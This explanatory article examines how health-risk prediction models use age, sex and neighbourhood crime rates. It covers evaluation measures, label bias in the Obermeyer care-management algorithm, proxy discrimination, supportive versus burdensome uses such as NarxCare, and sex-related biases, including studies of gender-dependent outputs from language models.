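# Age, sex and neighbourhood crime rates as inputs to health-risk prediction: signal, proxy discrimination, audits and law

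## Health-risk classifiers and the disputed features

A health-risk classifier is a model that estimates a person's chance of a health outcome, such as a heart attack or an infection, and flags people whose estimate reaches a cut-off. Such models are now common in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from 2,203 US hospitals' answers to a 2025 survey that 70% of hospitals used predictive tools to estimate risks for inpatients and 59% used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

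Health-risk classifiers commonly use age and sex as inputs, and much more rarely use the crime rate of the area where a person lives. All three can make predictions more accurate, but they also draw objections because age and sex are protected characteristics under discrimination law, and a crime rate can act as a proxy for others, especially race.

### From patient records to a flag

Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise developers to decide at the start whom the model is for, which outcome it predicts, who will use it and where, and which clinical decision it will inform.

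UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months, is simple enough to show each step from patient records to a clinical decision. Children this young cannot produce a urine sample on demand, so a doctor who wants one without delay has to use a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator helps the doctor decide whether to do so. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers worked from electronic health records. Each record supplied an outcome (infection or none) and a set of inputs, which statisticians call predictors and computer scientists call features. The 2022 version has six yes-or-no features: age under 12 months, sex together with circumcision, a fever above 39°C, no other source of fever, a fever lasting 48 hours or more, and a past urinary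 infection.

A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each feature, so that the estimated risks agree as closely as possible with the outcomes in the records. UTICalc uses logistic regression, which has this form:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆x₆))

The x's are the features and the b's are the weights. The formula turns any value of the sum in the brackets into a number between 0 and 1, which is the person's score. Newer machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, such as a large collection of small decision trees. They still use records with known outcomes to build a model that produces a score, a procedure called supervised learning.

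A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training records and then fail on new patients, a problem called overfitting. Developers guard against it by dividing the data. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* (Leist, Klee and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual division: a training set for estimating the weights, a validation set for choosing among candidate models, and a test set, used in neither step, that gives an unbiased estimate of the error. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from another place, period or setting.

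A risk score affects care only once someone attaches a cut-off and an action to it. In UTICalc, a risk of 2% or more leads to a recommendation for a catheter sample. A second model then adds the urine results, and a risk of 5% or more leads to antibiotics. Other tools have several bands. The 2026 US guideline on blood lipids, reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), sorts adults by their ten-year risk of disease from clogged arteries, chiefly heart attack and stroke. Risk is low below 3%, borderline from 3%, intermediate from 5% and high from 10%.

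### How to tell whether it works

Studies of these models often use six measures, all of which can be illustrated with one set of counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Surgeons can use the model to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer. At a cut-off of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer (true positives) and 164 did not (false positives). Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer (false negatives) and 296 did not (true negatives).

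| Measure | Meaning | In the ovarian example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the outcome whom the model flags | 414 of 434 women with cancer, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460 women without cancer, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 414 of 578 flagged women, or 72% |
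| AUROC | Chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing | 0.91, so the woman with cancer scores higher in about 91 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome | Imperfect: 23% more cancers than the predicted risks add up to |
| Net benefit | True positives minus false positives, with false positives weighted by how much harm they do relative to a case found | 0.44, as good as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless advanced surgery |

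Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, while PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. On the day of the prediction, the doctor and patient know only whether the patient was flagged. The two measures can differ widely when the outcome is uncommon. At its 2% cut-off, UTICalc has a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 35%, and roughly 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary infection. These figures imply that only about one flagged child in ten has the infection.

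AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) has a different limitation because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4% and might well decline a biopsy. Only a calibration check would catch the error. A model can also be calibrated on average but overestimate risk for one group of patients and underestimate it for another.

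None of the first five measures settles whether anyone should use the model. Van Calster and colleagues are firm that no value of AUROC marks a model as useful, because AUROC takes no account of what a missed case or a false alarm costs. Net benefit does. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula in this form:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

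TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people, and p is the cut-off risk. The weight p/(1 − p) follows from the meaning of a cut-off, which is the risk at which the expected benefit and harm of acting should balance. For a person whose risk is exactly p, acting brings a benefit B with probability p and a harm H with probability 1 − p, so p × B = (1 − p) × H. The harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case, H/B, is therefore p/(1 − p). A cut-off of 10% gives a weight of 1/9, which means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each case found. UTICalc's 2% cut-off gives 1/49.

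The ovarian model scores 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. The usual comparisons are acting on nobody, which scores zero, and acting on everybody. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would score 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9, or 0.43. The difference, about 0.014, looks small. Where the default is to treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend restating it as interventions avoided. Here that means about 13 fewer needless advanced operations per 100 women, after a deduction for the cancers the model misses.

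All of this requires a defensible cut-off, which should be based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives one patient in a hundred an equally serious side effect. A patient at 10% risk breaks even, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the break-even point would drop to 5%. Reasonable people will still disagree, and the clinicians consulted about ADNEX gave cut-offs from 5% to 40%. A common shortcut is to pick the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity in the data. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

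### Personal attributes and features of a place

Some features, such as age, sex, blood pressure or a past diagnosis, describe the person. An area-level feature describes where the person lives and has the same value for everyone recorded as living there.

In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) treat sex as having several dimensions, including the sex assigned at birth, the legal sex on identity documents, and biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender is social and includes a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither, how the person presents to others, and the norms and institutions that treat men and women differently. Sex and gender can each affect health in different ways.

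Model builders often confuse sex and gender. On MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators that millions of clinicians use, Deb and colleagues found 84 tools with a field for sex or gender. In 16 of them the label did not match the options, usually because a field headed "gender" offered male and female. Patient records add to the confusion. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study of 1.5 million adults at one US health system, in which every patient had a legal sex on file but only 20% had an entry for gender identity or sex assigned at birth. A column headed "gender" in a training set may therefore hold legal sex. The difference does not affect most patients, but it can change a transgender patient's score and treatment. For instance, one widely used stroke score counts sex and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe blood thinners.

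Those 84 tools came from a total of 821, so sex is far from universal in clinical calculators. But age and sex are close to standard in models of chronic disease. Of the 16 studies in *Prediction models for progression from prediabetes to diabetes*, a 2026 review, 14 used age and 13 used sex. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, a 2024 review, counted age in 400 models, sex in 357 and cholesterol in 276. Models use age and sex mostly for practical reasons. Almost every health record contains both, they cost nothing to collect, and many diseases vary with them in ways that doctors have long known and can partly explain.

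Health-risk models use area-level features because medical records contain little about a patient's circumstances. Income, schooling and housing are often missing or recorded in free text that a statistical program cannot use, and surveys are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore commonly use figures for the patient's ZIP code instead, as *Comparison of predicting cardiovascular disease hospitalization* explains. Mainstream medicine has accepted some of the disputed features. The US lipid guideline relies on PREVENT, a set of equations that include age and are separate for women and men. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, an expanded version also includes the Social Deprivation Index, a measure of disadvantage in the patient's area.

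A well-off patient can live in a poor district, so treating the district's average as the patient's own condition is an error, known as the ecological fallacy. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* recommends treating area-level figures as exposures, meaning descriptions of a person's surroundings. Bensken, McGrath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* that in practice people often use these figures as substitutes for individual hardship.

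Crime rates have no such established role in medical prediction. In the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome*, which concerns heart disease, the most commonly considered social variables were race or ethnicity, education and income. An exception is *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which included several crime rates in a model meant to guide offers of preventive medicine.

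General advice on choosing features helps to explain why crime is an unusual one. Efthimiou and colleagues favour features that clinics routinely measure by an established, reliable method and that have a proven or suspected causal link to the outcome. They would also allow features that merely correlate with the outcome, but warn that these may predict it less well in other settings. A recorded crime rate, meaning offences in police records per head of population, comes from outside the clinic, and someone has to match it to each patient's address. It can differ from the rate of offences people actually commit, and its causal link to most diseases is much harder to trace than that of age.

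### Proxies and the dispute

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, age, race or disability, whose use in decisions is subject to legal or moral limits. A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is an input that carries information about something else, such as group membership, because the two are correlated.

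Proxies are common in medicine, and calling a variable a proxy does not imply that using it is wrong. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes the Social Deprivation Index as a ZIP-code-based proxy for social conditions, and notes that PREVENT uses it in place of race, which the older US heart equations included. Race itself has served as a proxy for supposed biological differences, a use that Anderson and colleagues say risks building social prejudice into the model. A crime rate is not a sensitive attribute, since it describes a place. But where people of different races or incomes live in different districts, it carries information about both, and a model can pick up that information even if race is not an input.

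These features are disputed because the same input can direct help to people at risk or single them out for who they are or where they live. According to *Beyond race* (Lora, Schwinne and colleagues, 2026), models that identify people at risk of HIV may bring more of them to preventive medicine, but models that rely on race to do so may deepen the stigma that Black people already face.

Whether a disputed feature is acceptable depends largely on how the prediction will be used. In a prevention programme, a high score leads to an offer, such as a statin or a drug to prevent HIV, which the patient can refuse. In care management, it brings extra attention, perhaps a follow-up call to a patient who seems likely to return to hospital. In triage, staff time and beds are limited, so moving one patient up the list moves another down. An insurer, where the law allows it, could use a similar estimate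 to raise a premium, which only disadvantages the person with the high score. Someone could therefore consistently support using a neighbourhood crime rate in a prevention model and object to it in an insurance model.

Removing a disputed input also does not settle the dispute. The first version of UTICalc (2018) included race and recommended catheter samples less readily for Black children. The developers removed race in 2022. Anderson and colleagues caution that removing race from a model can reduce one bias and introduce others, and that the net effect on patients depends heavily on the clinical setting.

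## Choosing the outcome and what a high score leads to

A feature can make a model fairer or less fair, depending on which outcome the model predicts and what happens to the people it flags. Developers need to settle both before they can judge age, sex or a crime rate as an input.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

A model learns from a recorded outcome, which computer scientists call the label. Often nobody records the outcome that matters, so developers use a substitute, such as arrests for crimes or medical bills for medical need. Label bias is the error that arises when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this bias harder to detect than others. One reason is that a model can predict the recorded outcome equally well for every group and still be wrong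 about the outcome that matters.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex needs extra nursing help and primary care appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Primary care doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and a prompt to consider enrolling them. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

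The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

But the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so an audit that compared only predicted and actual costs would have missed the gap in health. That gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and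 child care, as well as lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. This table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

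| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although none of the three models used race. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

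The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, calling on it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). When the study came out, UnitedHealth had said that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).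 That was true, but it did not answer the objection. The company also said that the score was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. All these figures describe the algorithm as it was in the 2010s and are no guide to the products now on sale.

Cost is a reasonable label when the user needs to predict costs. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, adjusts its payments to each patient's expected cost. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a model that predicts one-year costs.

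### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding a feature can make a risk model worse when its training label is biased. Many model builders assume an extra feature can only help, since the fitting procedure will give a useless one little weight. The paper considers a model that uses features X to predict a true outcome Y but is trained on a recorded label Y′. Its rule is to leave out a candidate feature Z if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with Y′ but is either uncorrelated with Y or correlated with Y in the opposite direction.

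The proof covers models whose prediction is linear in Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

c²v − 2c × Cov(Y, Z | X)

Here c is the weight the model gives to Z, v is the average variance of Z among people with the same X, and Cov(Y, Z | X) is the average covariance of Z with the true outcome among those people. The first term is always positive, so it adds error. The model is fitted only to the recorded label, Y′, so c has the same sign as the correlation between Z and Y′. If the correlation between Z and Y has the opposite sign, the second term adds error too.

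Since c equals Cov(Y′, Z | X)/v, adding Z reduces the error only if its covariance with the true outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large, so matching signs alone are not enough. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the two covariances are equal and the usual advice to include more information holds.

An area-level feature can fail this test where policing is uneven. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose also that the neighbourhood has no effect on how people behave, but heavier policing makes an arrest more likely for any given offence. The person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend in future. That person may still be more likely to be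 arrested again, in which case a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score, even though they are less likely to offend.

In their supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive formulas for a simple version of this situation in which every variable has a variance of 1. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and each of the other links has a strength of 0.4, then among people with equal arrest records, heavier policing has a covariance of +0.310 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. Including the neighbourhood would improve predictions of offending only if its effect on behaviour reached about 0.38, almost as strong as its direct effect on arrests.

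The paper's first case study uses records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without the district was better at identifying simulated offenders when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the model with the district was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Because the correct assumption can't be determined from the arrest data, deciding whether to include the district requires outside knowledge of policing.

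For the second case study, the researchers revisited the care-management problem with a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used 128 measures of current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. This is direct evidence that dropping features can improve both accuracy and fairness when the label is wrong. It does not show that including age or sex made the larger model worse, because the researchers removed them together with past costs and race.

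A neighbourhood crime rate could distort a health model's scores if it affects how an illness gets recorded. Suppose courts send people for assessment after drug arrests, and a model predicts recorded diagnoses of drug dependence. Heavily policed areas would have more diagnoses for the same amount of drug use, and including the crime rate could make scores there too high. But if high-crime districts have few clinics, illness there may go unrecorded, and a model could give lower scores to people who are sicker. The risk of such errors is much smaller for an outcome such as death, which officials record almost everywhere.

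### Supportive uses

A supportive use of a model offers something to the people it flags, while a burdensome use denies them something, charges them more or puts them under scrutiny. In a supportive use, errors do the most harm to people who are wrongly missed, as happened to Black patients in care management, whereas in a burdensome use they do the most harm to people who are wrongly flagged. A feature that inflates scores in heavily policed districts would therefore bring residents extra help if the use is supportive and extra penalties if it is burdensome.

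Even criminal records can be used to help people. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, where mental health staff contacted people who had been in jail and offered them care. The researchers linked records from the county's jail, mental health centre, ambulance service and health department with arrests from its two largest police departments. They trained a model to predict who would be booked into jail again within a year. Its features included age, gender, race, homelessness, mental health history and past jail bookings.

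The people with the highest scores stood out for being young and having recently been in jail. More than 80% of the top 100 had left jail within the previous 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else. Most of the top 100 were under 30, and about three-quarters had first gone to jail before they were 25. In the last year of test data, 82 of the top 100 returned to jail. This was only 12% better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year.

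A randomised trial then tested whether outreach helped. From May 2019 to January 2020, the researchers gave staff a list of 100 people each month, made up of 40 with the highest scores, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. Staff did not know which group a person came from. They telephoned and then knocked on the door, or sent a letter once the pandemic began. A control group could still use the county's existing services. The paper's table counts 1,523 participants, although its text gives a total of 3,221. For the highest-risk group, 508 people by the table's count, the results over the following year were these:

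| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 percentage points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 percentage points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 percentage points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect. The trial gives good evidence that outreach led more people to use mental health services. It does not show whether outreach kept anyone out of jail, partly because the pandemic cut the county's jail bookings by about 40% during the follow-up year. In the lower-risk groups, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

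This study used jail bookings as the label, and whether that is a good choice depends on the model's purpose. Bookings depend on police activity as well as behaviour, so they are a biased measure of offending. But they are the relevant outcome, whatever their cause, if a programme aims to keep people out of jail. They are a weaker guide to who needs mental health care or would respond to an offer of it. The researchers therefore tested several levels of risk, because the highest-risk people might have had needs too great for a phone call to help. Selection was also uneven in earlier work with the same score, despite the supportive purpose. White people who later returned to jail were 50% more likely to be selected than non-white people who did.

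Some programmes now directly predict how much a patient will benefit from help. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are high but who can gain little from a care manager. They followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how much care management was likely to reduce that risk. The switch was associated with 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month. The clinics were not assigned at random, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, which provided the care management, so the result needs independent confirmation.

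Area-level features can also be used to support patients. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* describes a payment model for Massachusetts' Medicaid programme that includes neighbourhood measures of social risk, so that practices whose patients have greater needs receive more money. Because such models can perpetuate underpayment for minority patients, the researchers checked the payments by racial group.

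### Burdensome uses

Critics often warn that insurers could use neighbourhood data to raise prices. In 2018, ProPublica's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You* showed that the data company LexisNexis was selling health-risk scores based on 442 non-medical attributes of each person. Its sources included criminal records and data on neighbourhood safety. The insurer Aetna had bought personal details of millions of Americans from a data broker and combined them with its own patient records.

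The companies denied using the data to set prices. LexisNexis said that its scores were only for helping patients get care and that its contracts prohibited using them in pricing, but it would not show ProPublica a contract. It also cited three federal laws that it said prevented such use, then backed away from that claim when the reporter pointed out that the laws did not seem to apply. Aetna said that it used the data to predict repeat hospital visits and offer help. But an employee of Milliman, an actuarial firm that used the LexisNexis scores, said of pricing, "There could be an opportunity." ProPublica documented no case in which an insurer had charged someone more because of a score.

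A second dispute concerns NarxCare, a product that summarises a patient's prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants. Doctors and pharmacists can check its scores, which draw on state databases of controlled drugs, before supplying more of these drugs. Patients have complained that they lost treatment because of high scores. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes the case of Elizabeth Amirault, who was in severe pain and awaiting a hip replacement in 2022. She said a nurse practitioner told her that her score was too high for him to give her narcotics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that risk scores from undisclosed algorithms could produce biased results.

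Some critics also allege that NarxCare uses criminal records (*Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*). The vendor, Appriss Health, advertised in its *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) that the product's predictive risk scores could use data from outside the prescription databases, which "may include" criminal justice data. The company, now called Bamboo Health, says in its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* that no part of NarxCare has ever contained criminal history, and that its overdose score uses ten inputs, all from the prescription databases. Both statements could be true if the 2019 sheet described an option that no customer used. The evidence does not show that any patient's score included a criminal record.

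Bamboo Health also says that no one should deny a patient medication on the basis of NarxCare alone. A petition asking the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to act against the product had drawn more than 1,000 comments by May 2025, according to Medscape Medical News' *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025). The company maintains that the software is exempt from the agency's oversight.

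### Questions to settle before choosing features

1. **Which outcome should the programme change, and how does the label differ from it?** *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The answer should name the people whose illness is likely to go unrecorded.

2. **Can anyone measure the true outcome for a sample of people?** Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using even a small sample to test how each feature affects predictions of the true outcome. The method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared cost and illness as labels in the care-management data with only 1,024 records, 3% of the total.

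3. **Does a proposed feature affect how the outcome is recorded?** If it does, and no sample is available, developers can simulate the true outcome under several plausible assumptions. A feature that helps under only some of them needs a reason from outside the data.

4. **Should the programme reach the people at highest risk or those it can help most?** The second aim requires evidence about what the intervention does, preferably from a trial.

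5. **What happens to someone the model gets wrong?** That person may be unable to see the score. LexisNexis refused to give ProPublica's reporter any health scores, on the ground that it would have calculated them for the reporter's insurer. Patients cannot open NarxCare either, although they can request the prescription data behind it and ask the state to correct errors.

6. **Who else could obtain the score, and what would stop them from using it for another purpose?** A contract that outsiders cannot read gives the people being scored little assurance.

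## What age and sex tell a model

Age and sex can predict a health outcome because people of different ages and sexes differ in their biology, in how they live, and in how readily doctors diagnose their illnesses. A fitted model combines these differences in its weights for age and sex, and the weights alone do not show how much each one contributes. This matters because differences in diagnosis, unlike differences in biology, are a form of label bias.

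### Biology, social roles and diagnosis

Biology probably plays a large part in abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that kills up to 90% of patients if it bursts. Men have aneurysms more often, but women's burst at three to four times the rate, according to Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025) in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*. They cite laboratory evidence that sex hormones affect how cells in the artery wall produce elastin and collagen, the proteins that make the wall springy and strong. Their group had earlier seen a trend towards weaker wall tissue in women, so the mechanism is plausible but not settled.

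Sexual trauma during military service is an example of exposure through social roles. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) asks every veteran in its care whether they experienced it, and about one in three women and one in 50 men say yes, according to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). Women veterans with this history have a higher risk of suicide. A model without the history can use sex as a weak proxy for it, but it will then score women who were assaulted the same as women who were not.

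Autism shows how diagnosis can create a sex difference. Doctors have long diagnosed it in about four males for every female. BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males* describes research on 2.7 million people born in Sweden between 1985 and 2022. Diagnoses peaked at ages 10 to 14 for boys and 15 to 19 for girls, and by age 20 the ratio was close to one to one. A model trained on diagnoses made before age 10 would therefore give girls low scores. Those scores would predict early diagnosis well but, if the later diagnoses are correct, would underestimate girls' likelihood of being autistic.

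The true ratio of autistic males to females is still in dispute. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* found that new diagnoses among women in the UK and Sweden had overtaken those among men, whereas population surveys suggest about 3.5 males for every female. Doctors may have become better at recognising autism in women, or may now apply the diagnosis more broadly. Until researchers settle this, a developer cannot correct the diagnosis labels by assuming equal rates for both sexes.

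### When untested patients count as healthy

Many models take their label from a test result and treat everyone without a result as free of the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analyse what happens when doctors test one group less than another. If the test is accurate, the recorded rate in each group is

share with a recorded case = share with the disease × share of those people whom doctors test

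Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men who have it but only 50% of the women who do. The records will show the disease in 8% of men and 5% of women. A model trained on these records that uses sex will reproduce those figures, although the true risks are equal. If doctors then use the model's scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer women, and the next training records will be more distorted.

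Unequal testing does not always make a model less accurate for the undertested group. Chang and colleagues show that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups if the groups have the same features and the same risk at each value of those features, and if the features don't reveal which group a patient belongs to. In the example above, such a model would underestimate risk equally for both sexes. Adding sex as an input violates the last condition, so this equality is no longer guaranteed.

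Leaving sex out does not reliably fix this either, because other features carry information about it. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* trained models on heart failure data with sex included, with sex removed, with only biochemical features, and with only clinical features. With every set, the models tended to predict disease too often in men and too rarely in women.

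A language model's output can depend on a patient's sex even when no developer chose it as a feature, because it appears in the text of the record. *EQUITRIAGE (2026)* changed only the patient's gender in written emergency cases and compared the urgency that several models assigned. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent in 91 cases and the male version as less urgent in 10. The corresponding ratio for Gemini-3-Flash was 4.8 to 1. These differences do not prove error, because the study had no data on patient outcomes and a correct risk estimate may depend on sex. But doctors' past neglect of women with chest pain is a plausible cause.

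Changing the gendered words in a record can have a similar effect. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Rickman, who swapped these words in 617 real long-term care records and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk in objective language for men, but described the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. A risk model that used Gemma's summaries would receive different evidence about men and women whose records were otherwise identical.

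### Standing in for circumstances

Age and sex also carry information about circumstances that developers could record but often do not. RAND's *A Needs Assessment of Women Veterans in Western Pennsylvania*, for example, lists caregiving demands among the barriers to VA care. The table gives examples of how a model could pick up such circumstances and whom it would then misjudge.

| Circumstance | How age or sex can carry it | Who gets a misleading score |
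|---|---|---|
| Caring duties | Women more often look after relatives, and carers may put off appointments | Men who are carers, and women who are not |
| Type of work | Men hold most jobs in trades with heavy exposure to dust | Women in those trades |
| Insurance status | Most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, so some illnesses first enter the records then | Uninsured people just under 65 |
| Length of medical record | Older patients have had more years in which to collect diagnoses | Older patients who have recently changed health system |

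These links can fail to hold when a model is used in a new place. Turning 65 has no effect on insurance in a country that covers everyone, so a weight learned from American records would be wrong there even if ageing has the same effect on the body. One way to test for such a link is to add a direct measure of the other factor, such as months of insurance cover, and refit the model. If the weight on age falls sharply, age was probably serving partly as a substitute for that factor. If the weight barely changes, the link may still exist and the new measure may be too poor to show it.

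### One model or one for each sex

When a disease behaves differently in women and men, a developer can train a separate model for each sex. Kerr and colleagues tried this on 537 patients with aortic aneurysms, 159 of them women, from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the Mayo Clinic's health system. Surgeons decide whether to operate mainly by the aneurysm's diameter. The researchers gave their models clinical data along with measurements of the aneurysm's shape and estimates of the stress on its wall, both calculated from each patient's first available CT scan. The models predicted whether an aneurysm would become "unstable", meaning that it ruptured or a surgeon repaired it.

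They trained a general model on everyone, one model on women and one on men, and held back 20% of patients for testing. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. Averaging the five results gives these AUROCs:

| Patients | General model (range) | Sex-specific model (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.87 (0.82–0.95) |
| Men | 0.72 (0.69–0.78) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |

The paper's headline figures, 0.946 against 0.838 for women and 0.890 against 0.775 for men, come from the best split for each model. The averages point the same way but rest on very few cases. Only 36 women had unstable aneurysms, so a test set contained about seven. In a second experiment, which trained on equal numbers of men and women, the general model's AUROC for women averages 0.67 and drops to 0.41 in one split, which is worse than guessing. The general model's results differ too much between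 the two experiments to support a firm estimate of the benefit.

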